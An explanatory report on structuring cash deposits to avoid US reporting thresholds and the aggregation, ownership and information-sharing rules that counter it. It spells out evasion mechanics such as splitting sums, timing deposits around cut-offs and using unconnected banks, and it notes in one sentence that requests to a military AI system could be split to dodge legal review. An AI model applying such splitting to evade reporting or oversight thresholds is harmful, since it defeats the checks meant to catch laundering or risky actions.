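# Splitting Financial Transactions to Evade Reporting Thresholds, the Aggregation Rules That Counter It, and Their Lessons for Military AI Safeguards

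## What is structuring, and why does a fixed threshold invite it?

Structuring is arranging cash transactions so that a financial institution does not have to report them to the government. United States law requires banks and similar businesses to report cash transactions above $10,000, and people usually evade this requirement by dividing a large sum into smaller ones. For example, someone with $27,000 in cash might make three deposits of $9,000, none of which is large enough by itself to require a report.

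### Why the government wants to know about cash

Unlike a bank transfer, cash doesn't carry the sender's name and account number, which is why drug dealers and tax evaders like it and why the deposit counter is a sensible place to look for them. *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives cash reports, divides money laundering, or making criminal proceeds look legal, into three steps. In placement, the launderer puts the money into the financial system. In layering, he moves it, often by wire and through many accounts, to confuse anyone who tries to trace it. In integration, he uses further transactions to bring the money back into ordinary use, looking legitimate. Cash reports apply mainly to placement, when somebody has to hand over the notes and the money is still close to the crime.

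Congress created the reporting duty in 1970 with the Bank Secrecy Act. Freis (2012), in *Prepared Remarks of James H. Freis, Jr*, a speech he gave as FinCEN's director, quoted the Act's purpose as requiring institutions to keep records and make reports that have "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". The Act contained no dollar figure. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), Treasury chose $10,000 in a regulation finalised in 1972, although FinCEN's short history credits the figure to the Act itself. The difference has some practical importance because Treasury can amend its own regulation without a new statute. Yet it has kept the figure unchanged for more than fifty years despite inflation, and was still only considering an increase in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury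 Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

Officials presented the rules as a compromise from the start. George Shultz, Treasury Secretary when the regulations came out, wrote that they should serve law enforcement without unduly burdening banks or interfering with legitimate payments. Bank customers, a major bank, a trade association and the American Civil Liberties Union sued, arguing that the reports amounted to an unreasonable search of customers' affairs and that the paperwork placed unreasonable burdens on banks. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 1974. In 1976, in a case about copies of cheques and deposits that had helped to convict a man, it held that customers have no constitutional privacy right in the records their bank keeps. Freis noted the irony that this second government victory was the main reason Congress passed a financial privacy statute in 1978.

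### A report about size and a report about suspicion

The 1972 regulation introduced the currency transaction report, or CTR. eCFR's *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations, now requires one for each deposit, withdrawal, exchange of currency or other payment that involves more than $10,000 in currency. A deposit of exactly $10,000 does not by itself require a report, and neither does a cheque or wire transfer of any size. The threshold applies to one person's total cash in, or total cash out, over a business day.

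Banks, casinos and money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, currency exchangers and money transmitters, all file CTRs. Typically, the institution's software raises an alert when the cash goes over the limit, and staff then verify the identity of the conductor, the person carrying out the transaction. If the conductor is acting for somebody else, staff also collect details of that person, the beneficiary. The institution sends the completed form, with names, addresses and identification numbers, to FinCEN electronically, and eCFR's *§ 1010.306 Filing of reports* gives it 15 days to do so. A CTR doesn't require any suspicion of wrongdoing, so a restaurant depositing a good weekend's takings can trigger one just as a drug dealer can. Banks may exempt some customers, such as government departments, listed companies and certain established cash businesses.

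The people who read the reports are mostly investigators. FinCEN keeps the forms in a database, and 327 federal, state and local law enforcement agencies had direct access to it when GAO surveyed them. An investigator might search for a suspect's name to find previously unknown accounts, or look for leads that would open a new case. Some federal agencies also download the data in bulk and combine it with their own. Financial regulators use the reports too, mainly to check that institutions are complying. Institutions filed roughly 167 million CTRs in the ten fiscal years to 2023, and law enforcement did not open most of them.

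Unlike a CTR, a suspicious activity report, or SAR, depends on somebody's judgement about a particular customer. An institution files one when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves unlawful activity. The transaction must usually also reach a minimum size, which PYMNTS's summary of the current rules for banks gives as $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected violation and on whether the bank can identify a suspect. There is no minimum when the suspect is one of the bank's own insiders. A large transaction with an obvious explanation needs no SAR, but a modest one that makes no sense for the customer may well need one. Someone who deposits $15,000 in cash can ask about the CTR and get an answer, but the institution may not tell a customer that it is filing a SAR.

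SARs are much newer than CTRs. Before then, banks reported suspicions by sending multiple copies of a criminal referral form to their regulator and to law enforcement agencies, or by filing a CTR and ticking a box marking it as suspicious. Freis described this as a burden on both sides, since the agencies struggled to match the filings. Congress authorised Treasury to require SARs in 1992, in response to what a FinCEN timeline describes as law enforcement's need for more information on suspicious transactions. Treasury proposed a single centralised system in 1995, and the rules took effect for banks in April 1996. Over the following decade, the requirement spread to money services businesses, casinos, securities brokers, insurers and mutual funds.

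Treasury had hoped that the new suspicious activity report (SAR) would move the system away from what its 1995 announcement called the "mechanical reporting" of millions of large cash transactions and toward the "judicious reporting" of fewer, more significant ones. Filing figures from Freis suggest a more modest change. Between 2003 and 2011, banks, money services businesses, casinos and securities firms filed about 9.8 million SARs, while currency transaction reports (CTRs) averaged about 14 million a year, or roughly thirteen for every SAR. GAO also found that Treasury did little to reduce CTR requirements after the SAR was introduced. Because both reports remain in use, someone who keeps every deposit under $10,000 may avoid a CTR but still give the bank grounds to file a SAR.

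### What counts as structuring

The $10,000 rule was fourteen years old when Congress passed the first provision aimed specifically at people who divided their cash to stay under it, in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986. The Department of the Treasury added a definition of structuring to its regulations in 1989, and the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the banking regulators, repeats it in the manual that examiners use to inspect banks. Under that definition, a person structures a transaction if he conducts, or attempts to conduct, one or more currency transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. He may act alone, with others or on behalf of others. The transactions may be of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, and in any manner.

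Almost every phrase in that definition rules out a possible excuse. "One or more transactions" means that a single deposit can be enough. A person who holds $12,000, deposits $9,500 and takes the rest home, purely to avoid the form, fits the definition. "One or more financial institutions" covers the person who visits three banks, and "one or more days" covers the one who waits until tomorrow. The full text of the regulation, which the reference site QuickCEN reproduces, gives breaking down a single sum above $10,000 as one example of structuring. It also specifies that the transactions need not exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day. Without that sentence, the definition would have missed most of the people it was meant for, because they evade the report by staying under $10,000 at each bank each day.

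Because the definition leaves so much else open, purpose is nearly all that distinguishes structuring from ordinary banking. Suppose a shopkeeper takes in about $9,000 in cash a day and deposits it every evening. Over three evenings, her deposits look the same as those of the person splitting up $27,000, but only he is structuring, because only he means to evade a report. The definition also doesn't depend on where the money came from, so people can structure savings from an honest job as well as the proceeds of a robbery. A bank can't tell the purpose or the source from the deposits alone.

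Smurfing is structuring that uses several people to make the small transactions. The word comes from the comic-strip Smurfs, who are small and numerous. Many people treat the two words as synonyms, but the distinction is useful because when several people make the deposits, the bank has to work out that they are connected before it can add the deposits together. If the owner of the $27,000 gives $9,000 to each of two friends to deposit and deposits the last $9,000 himself, the bank sees three customers with one ordinary deposit each.

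### Why the threshold itself creates the problem

An organisation with more cases than it can review needs a way to leave some out, and size is a convenient criterion. It is quick to measure and requires no judgement, and small cases usually matter less than large ones. If banks had to report every cash deposit, an honest customer who deposited $200 would have a file at FinCEN, and investigators, who already leave most CTRs unopened, would have far more of them. A threshold therefore saves work for both the people who file reports and the people who read them, which is the bargain Shultz was describing.

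The bargain assumes that the person under review can't choose the size of the transaction, since only then is size a fair stand-in for importance. Someone depositing cash can choose it, because banknotes divide into almost any smaller amounts and add up to the original sum once they are in an account. He also knows the threshold. Treasury could hardly keep it secret when every bank in the country has to apply it, and a rule that binds the public has to be public. If each transaction is then judged on its own, a large case can pass through as a handful of small ones.

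If *S* is the sum and *T* is the largest amount that escapes a report, the number of transactions needed to avoid all reports is *S* divided by *T*, rounded up to the next whole number. For $27,000 and a limit of $10,000, that is 2.7 rounded up to three deposits, which could be $9,000 each, or two of exactly $10,000 and one of $7,000. Avoiding the report takes only two extra trips to the counter. A million dollars would take at least a hundred deposits, which is much more trouble for one person and part of the reason to hire smurfs. The effort of evading the threshold therefore rises only in proportion to the sum, and is trivial for someone who is just over the line.

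Lowering a fixed threshold makes structuring harder but still possible. FinCEN currently applies a much lower limit to money services businesses in certain postal areas of Texas and New Mexico, where it is looking for the cash of Mexican drug cartels. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) reports that from September 2026 to March 2027 these businesses must file a CTR on cash transactions of $1,000 or more. To stay under that limit, the owner of $27,000 would need at least 28 transactions instead of three. FinCEN evidently expects some people to go to that trouble, because it also encourages the businesses to file SARs on transactions that appear to dodge the $1,000 limit.

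Structuring also happens outside banking. The United States limited how much of a certain cold medicine a shop could sell to one customer because methamphetamine makers used it as an ingredient. The makers then sent buyers from shop to shop to purchase the permitted amount in each, which the police also called smurfing. A military AI system that handles routine requests by itself and sends only the large or risky ones to a lawyer has the same kind of threshold. Someone who wanted to avoid the lawyer's review could split one large request into several that each look routine.

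### Four answers in combination

United States law counters splitting in four ways, and the $27,000 example shows why one is not enough. The simplest is to add transactions together. Since 1987, Treasury has required institutions to treat several cash transactions as one when they know the transactions were made by or for the same person and the day's total exceeds $10,000. Three deposits of $9,000 at one bank on one afternoon would therefore still trigger a CTR.

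If the owner sends two friends with part of the money, the bank can add up the transactions only once it has linked the people, which is why a CTR has space for the beneficiary as well as the conductor. If he goes to three different banks, or comes back on three different days, no bank may have a daily total above $10,000 to report. The law then relies on punishing the purpose of evading the report. eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* prohibits structuring a transaction for that purpose, trying to, or helping someone else do it.

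A prohibition like that depends on someone noticing the conduct, and bank staff are usually best placed to do so. The fourth answer is therefore to have banks report suspicious patterns. If a customer whose account had never received more than a few hundred dollars in cash deposited $9,000 on each of three successive days, the bank would have an obvious reason to file a SAR, even though no CTR was ever due.

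## How do aggregation rules turn several transactions into one?

The federal rule in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they bring the day's cash in, or the day's cash out, to more than $10,000. The bank then files a CTR, as it would for a single transaction of that size.

Before 1987, banks' instructions to combine transactions appeared only on the back of the reporting form. *Money Laundering* (1990), a legal article, describes Treasury's decision to move them into the regulations as part of its response to courts that had left the problem to Congress. According to GAO, Treasury wanted to cover transactions that people had split up to avoid a report. The move mattered because instructions on the back of a form are presumably a weak basis for penalising a bank.

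FINRA's *Treasury Department Adopts Changes to the Requirements Concerning Financial Recordkeeping and Reporting* (1987), a notice to securities firms that reprints Treasury's announcement, records more than 300 comments on the package of changes that included the aggregation rule. Most of those who commented on aggregation had concerns, mainly about how much a bank had to know and whether it would need new computers to find out. Treasury changed a few words, promised that no one would have to buy new computers, and brought the rule into force on 8 May 1987.

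### Which cash goes into the total

A bank counts all its domestic branches as one institution, along with any facility, wherever it is, that keeps records of those branches' transactions. A customer therefore can't avoid the $10,000 threshold by splitting a transaction between branches, and the bank must still combine the amounts when its records are kept in another building.

The bank totals cash in and cash out separately. Someone who deposits $8,000 in the morning and withdraws $5,000 in the afternoon has moved $13,000, but neither total exceeds $10,000, so no report is due. The bank also cannot subtract one total from the other. If a customer deposits $12,000 and withdraws $5,000, his cash in is still $12,000 and the bank must report it.

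Cash in covers more than deposits. FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a chapter of the bank examiners' manual, also lists loan payments, purchases of certificates of deposit, wire transfers paid for in cash, and cash loaded onto prepaid cards. So a customer who uses cash to deposit $4,000, pay $4,000 off a loan and buy a $3,000 money order has brought in $11,000, although he might think of the three transactions as unrelated.

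Accounts also matter little, because the bank adds up a person's cash rather than an account's balance. Treasury explained in 1987 that one person might spread cash over several accounts, that several people might pay into the same one, and that many reportable transactions involve no account at all. Adding up cash by person raises the question of who counts as the same person.

### How long a business day lasts

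Treasury first proposed to define the business day as the "banking day", but commenters pointed out that a bank's opening hours may differ from its working hours. Treasury settled on the day on which the bank routinely posts a transaction to the customer's account, as the bank normally tells its customers, for example with a sign at the teller's window. BankersOnline's *Part 1010*, a reprint of the current definitions, still has this wording.

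A bank may end its business day in the middle of the afternoon. If the cut-off is 2 p.m., a customer can deposit $9,000 at 1:55 and another $9,000 at 2:05. The deposits fall on different business days, so the bank does not have to file a currency transaction report (CTR), even though it received $18,000 within ten minutes. When Treasury defined structuring in 1989, it included a pair of deposits on either side of a 2 p.m. cut-off among its examples of typical evasion.

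A bank must treat deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday as if it had received them on the next business day. Suppose a customer puts $9,000 into the night deposit box on Friday evening, on Saturday and again on Sunday, at a bank that next posts transactions on Monday. The bank counts all $27,000 as Monday's cash and must file a CTR, even though he made the deposits on three different calendar days. It also adds any cash he deposits at the counter on Monday morning to that total.

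Any window with a fixed start and finish lets people exceed the limit around the cut-off. With a limit of $10,000 per business day, someone can deposit $10,000 just before the cut-off and another $10,000 just after it without triggering a report. A rolling window, which covers the 24 hours up to each transaction, would close that gap, because the second deposit would trigger a report unless the person waited a day. Treasury's 1987 rule used "any twenty-four hour period" for casinos, which, unlike banks, have no posting day. A rolling count takes more work, because the institution has to recalculate the total at every transaction instead of resetting it once a day.

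### What the bank has to know

The duty to add transactions together applies only if the institution knows that the same person is behind them. Under Treasury's fairly broad definition, a bank knows this if a partner, director, officer or employee knows it, or if an existing system at the bank can put the transactions together. A bank also counts as knowing if it suspects that a customer is splitting his cash and deliberately avoids finding out. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and Treasury took the idea from a 1976 federal appeals court decision.

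But Treasury required a bank to use software to add up a customer's cash transactions only if the bank already had software that could do so. It urged other banks to consider this ability when they next replaced their systems. A bank with poor records therefore had a lighter duty than one with good records, which was slightly perverse. FFIEC now sets a higher standard in its examiners' manual, under which management must make sure the bank's systems or practices add up cash transactions throughout the bank. FFIEC also suggests that a senior manager approve any decision by staff to override the automatic total.

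A large institution's knowledge is usually scattered among many people, and a court dealt with that problem in the same year as the new rule. According to LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a customer named James McDonough visited one branch 31 times between May 1983 and July 1984 to withdraw large sums in cash, using several cheques at a time, each for less than $10,000. The appeals court held that a bank must report a single lump sum of more than $10,000 in cash even if the customer presents several smaller cheques to get it. It also held that a company can be found to have wilfully broken the reporting law because of what its employees know collectively, even if each clerk knows only part of it, or because it was flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

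Who within a business has to file is a separate question. A money transmitter, a company that wires cash for customers, often works through shops that act as its agents. FinCEN's ruling *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) describes a customer who gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents on the same day, asking both to wire the money to the same person. Neither agent knows about the other's transaction, but the company they work for knows about both.

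FinCEN ruled that the company must file, because its agents are part of the same financial institution, the customer's cash in is $14,000, and the company knows the total. Each agent saw an ordinary $7,000 transfer, so neither has to file on the cash coming in. The questioner also asked whether it would matter if the money went to two different recipients. The company would still have to file on the cash in, because the same customer handed over $14,000, but the number of recipients could affect reporting on the cash out. An agent that pays one recipient the whole $14,000 in cash must report the payout, whereas two recipients collecting $7,000 each would both stay under the limit.

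The ruling puts the duty to report on whoever has the information, which seems right, but aggregation then depends on somebody having it. If the customer had gone to agents of two unrelated companies, neither company would have known about the full $14,000 or had to file a CTR.

Adding transactions together also means recording small ones before anyone can tell whether they matter. A teller who takes $4,000 in the morning can't know whether the same person will return with $7,000 in the afternoon, and by then it may be too late to ask who brought the first amount. GAO found that banks read the requirement differently. Some took the depositor's details at every transaction, some started at $500, and three large banks collected nothing below $10,000. A bank can tick a box for "aggregate transactions" on the form if it has identified none of the people who brought the cash, all the transactions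 were under the limit, and at least one took place at a teller's window. In those cases, investigators learn whose money it was but not who brought it in.

The reports can also become unwieldy. One large bank told GAO of CTRs with more than 750 parties, which it splits by region to fit in all the details. The aggregation rule was meant to reveal connections, but officials at two federal law enforcement bodies said that large combined reports may include unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify aggregation, and FinCEN agreed, though in May 2024 it was still working on a review that Congress had wanted by January 2022.

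### The $27,000 example

For example, the man with $27,000 in cash could split it into three deposits of $9,000 to his own account.

On a Tuesday, he deposits cash at three branches of the same bank. The branches count as one institution, so his cash deposits for the day total $27,000, and the bank must file a CTR if it knows that all three were his. It almost certainly does, because the money went into an account in his name and the bank's system shows all three entries.

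If he instead uses one branch on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, the bank's total is $9,000 each day. No CTR is due because no day's total exceeds $10,000, even if the same teller serves him each time and remembers him. When Treasury proposed its definition of structuring in June 1988, some financial institutions worried that they would have to keep running totals over more than one day. The Office of Regulatory Activities' *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* (1989), a bulletin for savings institutions, relayed Treasury's answer, given with the final rule in January 1989, that they needed no separate system for this because a CTR depends on one business day alone. If the teller becomes suspicious, the bank has to act on that suspicion through a different report.

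Finally, he might go to three unconnected banks on the Tuesday. Each bank receives $9,000, so again no CTR is due. Better software wouldn't help, because the rule combines only deposits made at a bank's own offices, and no bank can see the other two deposits. The total, the day and the size of each deposit are the same as in the three-branch case, so he avoids a report only because he used separate banks.

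Aggregation therefore works well against someone who makes all their transactions at one bank on the same day, but it does little about someone who waits a day between transactions or uses a second bank.

### Other rules, other windows

The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires businesses other than banks, such as car dealers, jewellers and lawyers, to report cash too. If they receive more than $10,000 in cash in the course of business, they must file Form 8300. The form covers a single transaction or several "related transactions", which can be spread over much more than one business day.

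Payments between the same customer and business within 24 hours are always related. In one official example, a man at a one-day auction buys one item for $9,240 and another for $1,732.50. The auction house must report the total of $10,972.50, even though it bills him separately for each item. Payments further apart are related if the business knows, or has reason to know, that each is one of a series of connected transactions. In the regulation's example, a coin dealer sells somebody $9,000 of gold coins for cash on each of three successive days, and must report all $27,000 if he knows or has reason to know that the sales are connected. A bank that received the same amounts on those days would not have to file a CTR.

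The two rules can give such different results partly because the Form 8300 regulation defines a transaction as the underlying event that leads the customer to pay, such as a sale or a loan repayment. A buyer who has a tacit agreement with a dealer to purchase $36,000 of gold bullion has made one transaction, even if they write four receipts for $9,000 each. A lawyer whose client pays $8,000 in cash in the first month of a criminal case and $4,000 in the second must report $12,000, because both payments are for the same legal work. A bank deposit usually has no underlying deal of this kind, since the customer just wants somewhere to put the cash.

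When a customer pays in instalments, the business adds the payments together for up to a year. FinCEN took this one-year rule from existing tax regulations. In the official example, a business receives $11,000 on 10 January and must report it by 25 January. It then receives $4,000 in February and $6,000 in March for the same transaction. These two payments total exactly $10,000, so it doesn't have to report them yet. A payment of $12,000 on 15 May brings the total since the first report to $22,000, and the business must file a second report by 30 May.

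The Form 8300 rule on branches is more lenient than the one for banks. It treats each branch as a separate recipient unless staff at a branch, or at a central office that links the branches, would ordinarily have reason to know who is paying at the others. A commodities broker whose branches send customer details to a central unit must therefore add together a customer's payments of $7,500 at one branch and $5,000 at another. But a racetrack with 100 betting windows doesn't have to report a gambler who bets $15,000 in cash in one afternoon, $3,000 at each of five windows, assuming that staff at one window don't normally learn who is betting at the others. A bank's branches automatically count as one institution, although the bank must still know that the same person is behind the transactions before it has to combine them.

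People who carry more than $10,000 in cash or similar instruments into or out of the United States must also report it. Treasury's rule normally adds up what a person carries in one calendar day, but if the person is trying to evade the report, the total covers "one or more days". A shop owner who carries each day's $9,000 takings home across the border can treat every trip separately, but the law treats a courier who splits $27,000 into trips on three different days to avoid the report as having carried it all at one time.

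The following table shows how each rule treats $9,000 on three successive weekdays.

| Rule | Normal window | What extends it | $9,000 a day for three weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR, for banks | One business day | Night, weekend and holiday deposits move to the next business day | No report |
| Form 8300, for other businesses | 24 hours, or a year for instalments | The business knows or has reason to know that the payments are connected | Report on $27,000 if it knows or has reason to know |
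| Carrying money across the border | One calendar day | The carrier's purpose is to evade the report | Report on $27,000 if that is the purpose |

Canada combines transactions made within 24 consecutive hours for its reports on large cash receipts. European Union law refers to linked transactions, which are identified by what they have in common, such as their origin, destination and purpose, as well as by how close together they are in time.

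### Why not simply use a longer window?

A longer window would slow people down. Suppose a bank added up cash over a rolling window of *w* business days. A person who wanted to deposit a large sum without ever exceeding the limit would need the same number of deposits as before, but would have to space them *w* business days apart. The time from the first deposit to the last would be (the number of deposits − 1) × *w*. For $27,000, which takes three deposits, that is two business days with today's one-day window, ten with a five-day window, and forty with a twenty-day window (about a calendar month).

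The delay matters more for larger sums. A million dollars takes 100 deposits, which at one bank would take 99 business days with a one-day window and 495, or roughly two years, with a five-day window. But the depositor could make ten deposits at each of ten unconnected banks and finish in 45 business days, even with the five-day window. A longer window slows him down, but no fixed window makes evasion impossible, and he can look up its length as easily as the threshold.

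Imposing that delay would also burden honest customers. A $10,000 limit over five business days averages $2,000 a day, so a café that deposited $2,100 every weekday would trigger a report each week. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every weekday evening triggers no reports under a one-day window, but would reach $45,000 over five days. For anyone with regular cash takings, lengthening the window has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Banks would also have to keep track of who brought in each small amount for longer, and they already disagree about how to do that for a single day.

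A window that depends on purpose avoids much of this. The courier at the border gains nothing by waiting a week between trips, because his purpose is still the same, and the honest shop owner doesn't have to add her trips together. But purpose can be hard to establish. At the border, the traveller must file the report himself and presumably knows why he is making three trips, although a customs officer who finds $9,000 in his bag may not. A bank must file a CTR on somebody else's behaviour. Its software can count dollars and days, but it can't tell a shopkeeper's takings from a split sum by those counts alone. If the bank's duty to file depended on the customer's purpose, it would have to judge that purpose before it knew whether a report was due, and it would risk a penalty whenever it guessed wrong.

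The "reason to know" test in Form 8300 lies somewhere between the two. It requires the coin dealer only to notice what a sensible dealer would notice, not to know what his customer intends. That is realistic when the same man buys $9,000 of gold three days running. The test would be much harder to apply at a bank where thousands of customers bring in cash every day and don't need to explain why.

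Treasury has kept the fixed day for CTRs. It is easy to apply, and a bank and its examiner can usually agree on whether a report was due. The ban on structuring and banks' own monitoring address splitting that takes longer than a day. That monitoring can cover weeks or months of transactions and compare them with what is normal for the customer.

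## Who counts as the same person?

eCFR's *Aggregation* requires a bank to combine cash transactions that it knows are "by or on behalf of any person". "By" refers to the conductor and "on behalf of" to the beneficiary, so a bank can link two deposits because the same person made them, or because different people made them for the same person. A company also counts as a person, which complicates aggregation when one individual owns several companies.

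### Linking by conductor and by beneficiary

FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), a guidance note for financial institutions, illustrates the conductor route with an employee who deposits $5,000 in cash into his own account and, later the same business day, $6,000 into his employer's. If the bank knows he made both deposits, it must file a currency transaction report (CTR) for $11,000. The CTR lists both the employee and his employer as beneficiaries, although neither account received more than $10,000 and the deposits may be otherwise unrelated.

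For the beneficiary route, suppose the owner of the $27,000 sends three helpers to the same bank on the same day, each with $9,000, which is below the $10,000 threshold. If all three pay the cash into his account, the bank can see that it received $27,000 on his behalf and must file a report.

The helpers could instead deposit the cash into their own accounts and pass it on to him later. They would still be acting on his behalf, but the bank has to file a CTR only if it knows that, and its system shows three customers who each deposited $9,000. The bank would know if the helpers told the teller whose money it was. The table also includes a variation in which one helper makes all the deposits.

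| What happens at the bank in one day | Largest total for one conductor | Largest known total for one beneficiary | CTR due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three helpers each pay $9,000 into the owner's account | $9,000 | $27,000 | Yes |
| Three helpers each pay $9,000 into their own accounts, and the bank doesn't know about the owner | $9,000 | $9,000 | No |
| The same, but the bank knows whose money it is | $9,000 | $27,000 | Yes |
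| One helper pays $9,000 into each of three friends' accounts | $27,000 | $9,000 | Yes, if the bank knows that one person made all three deposits |

Linking transactions by conductor is usually harder than linking them by beneficiary, because the beneficiary tends to be a customer whose details the bank already has, whereas the person at the counter may be a stranger. Many of the institutions that GAO interviewed called this a key challenge, and two banks suggested adding up transactions by beneficiary alone. That would save work, but the courier in the last row of the table would no longer trigger a report. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service also told GAO that a CTR may identify the person who brought in a business's cash when the bank's other records do not. FinCEN was still gathering views on whether it needs both kinds of linking.

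### Companies with the same owner

It is easier to set up three companies than to pose as three people. If each company had its own $10,000 reporting threshold, an owner could avoid reports by dividing cash among them. But if a bank always combined companies with the same owner, it would have to report a woman whose bakery and laundrette each deposited $6,000 in cash from an ordinary day's sales.

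FinCEN considered this problem in a 2001 ruling about a Mr Smith, the main owner of three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines. Each business had its own tax number and bank account, and its employees withdrew cash from that account during the day. When an account ran short, the cash came from any of the three accounts, regardless of which business needed it. The employees of all three businesses were paid from one account. The bank knew that Mr Smith was the main owner and had primary signing authority over every account.

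FinCEN decided that common ownership does not by itself require a bank to combine transactions. But it found that Mr Smith's businesses were not operating separately, so the bank should treat their cash transactions as one person's. For example, if employees of the three businesses withdrew $4,000 each on the same day, the bank would have to report $12,000 in cash out. FinCEN limited the ruling to the facts it had received, and other institutions asked what to do when the facts differed.

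The 2012 guidance answered them with a presumption that separately incorporated businesses are independent. A bank can set the presumption aside if what it learns in the ordinary course of business points the other way. Between them, the ruling and the guidance mention these signs:

- The same employees staff the businesses.
- The businesses operate from the same address.
- One business's account repeatedly pays another's expenses.
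- Business accounts repeatedly pay the owner's personal expenses.
- The businesses continually mix their money.

FinCEN did not say how much weight each of these facts carries, and it told banks that no universal rule applies. In its example, Company A and Company B have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds, so the bank has concluded that they are not independent. An employee of Company A then deposits $6,000 and an employee of Company B deposits $5,000 on the same day. The bank should file one CTR for $11,000 that lists both companies. It should keep combining the companies' transactions after that, whereas a bank that finds companies independent should treat their transactions separately.

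This is a sensible compromise, but the signs can indicate informality about as readily as evasion. A family that runs a shop and a café from one building with one bookkeeper may look like a single person, while a launderer who can afford separate premises, staff and accounts may look like three people. But if the same manager deposits cash for all the launderer's companies, the bank can still link the deposits because the same person made them. FinCEN also reminded Mr Smith's bank that it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it suspects that someone is trying to get around the reporting rules with a transaction, whoever owns the accounts.

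### Who is behind a company?

A bank can't consider common ownership until it knows who the owners are. Before May 2018, federal rules did not require banks to find out. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) states that this gap let criminals use the financial system anonymously. FinCEN's customer due diligence rule, issued in 2016, now requires banks to identify a company's beneficial owners, the individuals who own or control it. A beneficial owner may not be the beneficiary of a particular transaction, the person on whose behalf it is made.

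The rule's ownership test requires the bank to identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the company. Its control test adds one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, such as a senior executive. At most four people can own 25 percent each, so the bank needs no more than five names. If five siblings own 20 percent each, none of them meets the ownership test, and the bank may learn only who runs the business. Someone could also own 24 percent of each of ten companies without appearing in the bank's ownership records, as long as no company named him as the person in charge.

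For each beneficial owner, the bank collects a name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verifies the person's identity. National Law Review points out that verifying identity is different from establishing that the person owns the company. The bank may rely on the customer's account of who owns the company unless it knows facts that cast reasonable doubt on it. If the owner of the $27,000 set up a company and falsely named his cousin as its sole owner, the bank could confirm that the cousin's passport was genuine and never learn who supplied the cash.

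Originally, the bank had to identify and verify the owners again whenever a company opened another account, however little time had passed. Banks complained that this was extremely burdensome for customers who opened several accounts on the same day. In February 2026, FinCEN allowed them to limit the check to three occasions:

- when the company opens its first account with the bank;
- when the bank later knows facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question;
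- when the bank's own risk-based procedures require an update.

Banks can still check at every account opening. FinCEN accepted that repeated checks might produce useful information, but considered them increasingly inconsistent with a risk-based approach. The change makes linking depend more on the bank noticing when a company changes hands, because opening another account no longer automatically triggers a check.

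FinCEN proposed in November 2026 to make this relief permanent. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments, and the final rule would take effect 90 days after publication. The 25 percent test and the control test would not change. Banks could obtain ownership details from an outside source, such as a data vendor, if the customer certified them. This might help a bank find an owner the customer had left out, but the certification would still depend on the customer's honesty.

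The proposal would also stop banks from identifying a beneficial owner by an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authorities issue to people who can't get a Social Security number. These owners would have to give another number, such as a passport number. A bank that matches companies by their owners' identifiers would presumably need to make sure that the switch didn't make one owner appear as two in its records.

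Another open question is what should prompt a new check. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that FinCEN asked whether a bank's doubts about the "reliability" of its information are the right trigger, or whether the rule should also mention continuing accuracy. Information that was reliable when an owner gave it may be out of date if the owner has since sold the company.

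Banks get limited help from the government in identifying a company's owners. Treasury has narrowed a separate requirement for companies to report their owners directly. GAO has since flagged gaps in ownership information, according to an article in Compliance Alliance's *June 2026 Newsletters*, a trade publication for banks.

### Links between banks

If the three helpers go to three unconnected banks, each bank may know its own customer well without knowing that the other two exist. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 anti-terrorism law, lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist activity, and gives them a safe harbour from liability if they follow its conditions. Participation is voluntary, and both the sharing and receiving institutions must register with FinCEN.

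FinCEN updated its guidance on Section 314(b) in June 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, institutions may share personal details and alerts from their monitoring systems in real time. They may also tell each other about several accounts with the same or similar identifying information, which could connect helpers at different banks. Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026) also lists security camera footage and internet addresses. The sending bank doesn't need to know that the receiving bank has a customer involved.

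However, banks may not share SARs or reveal that one exists, except that institutions preparing a joint SAR may discuss the information that would go into it. A bank can therefore tell another bank about a suspicious deposit but may not disclose that it has already reported the depositor. The bank that receives the information must keep it confidential and use it only for permitted purposes.

These powers still leave many links undiscovered, mainly because a bank has nothing to share until it suspects something, and a single $9,000 deposit may not raise suspicion. Sphinx's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, a vendor's blog post, estimates that roughly 6,100 of the more than 324,000 institutions with reporting duties take part, or about 2 percent. The participants' share of all cash deposits could be much larger, since a big bank and a corner cheque casher each count as one institution.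 Foreign banks are mostly outside the scheme, although Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) notes an exception for those that United States law requires to have an anti-money-laundering programme.

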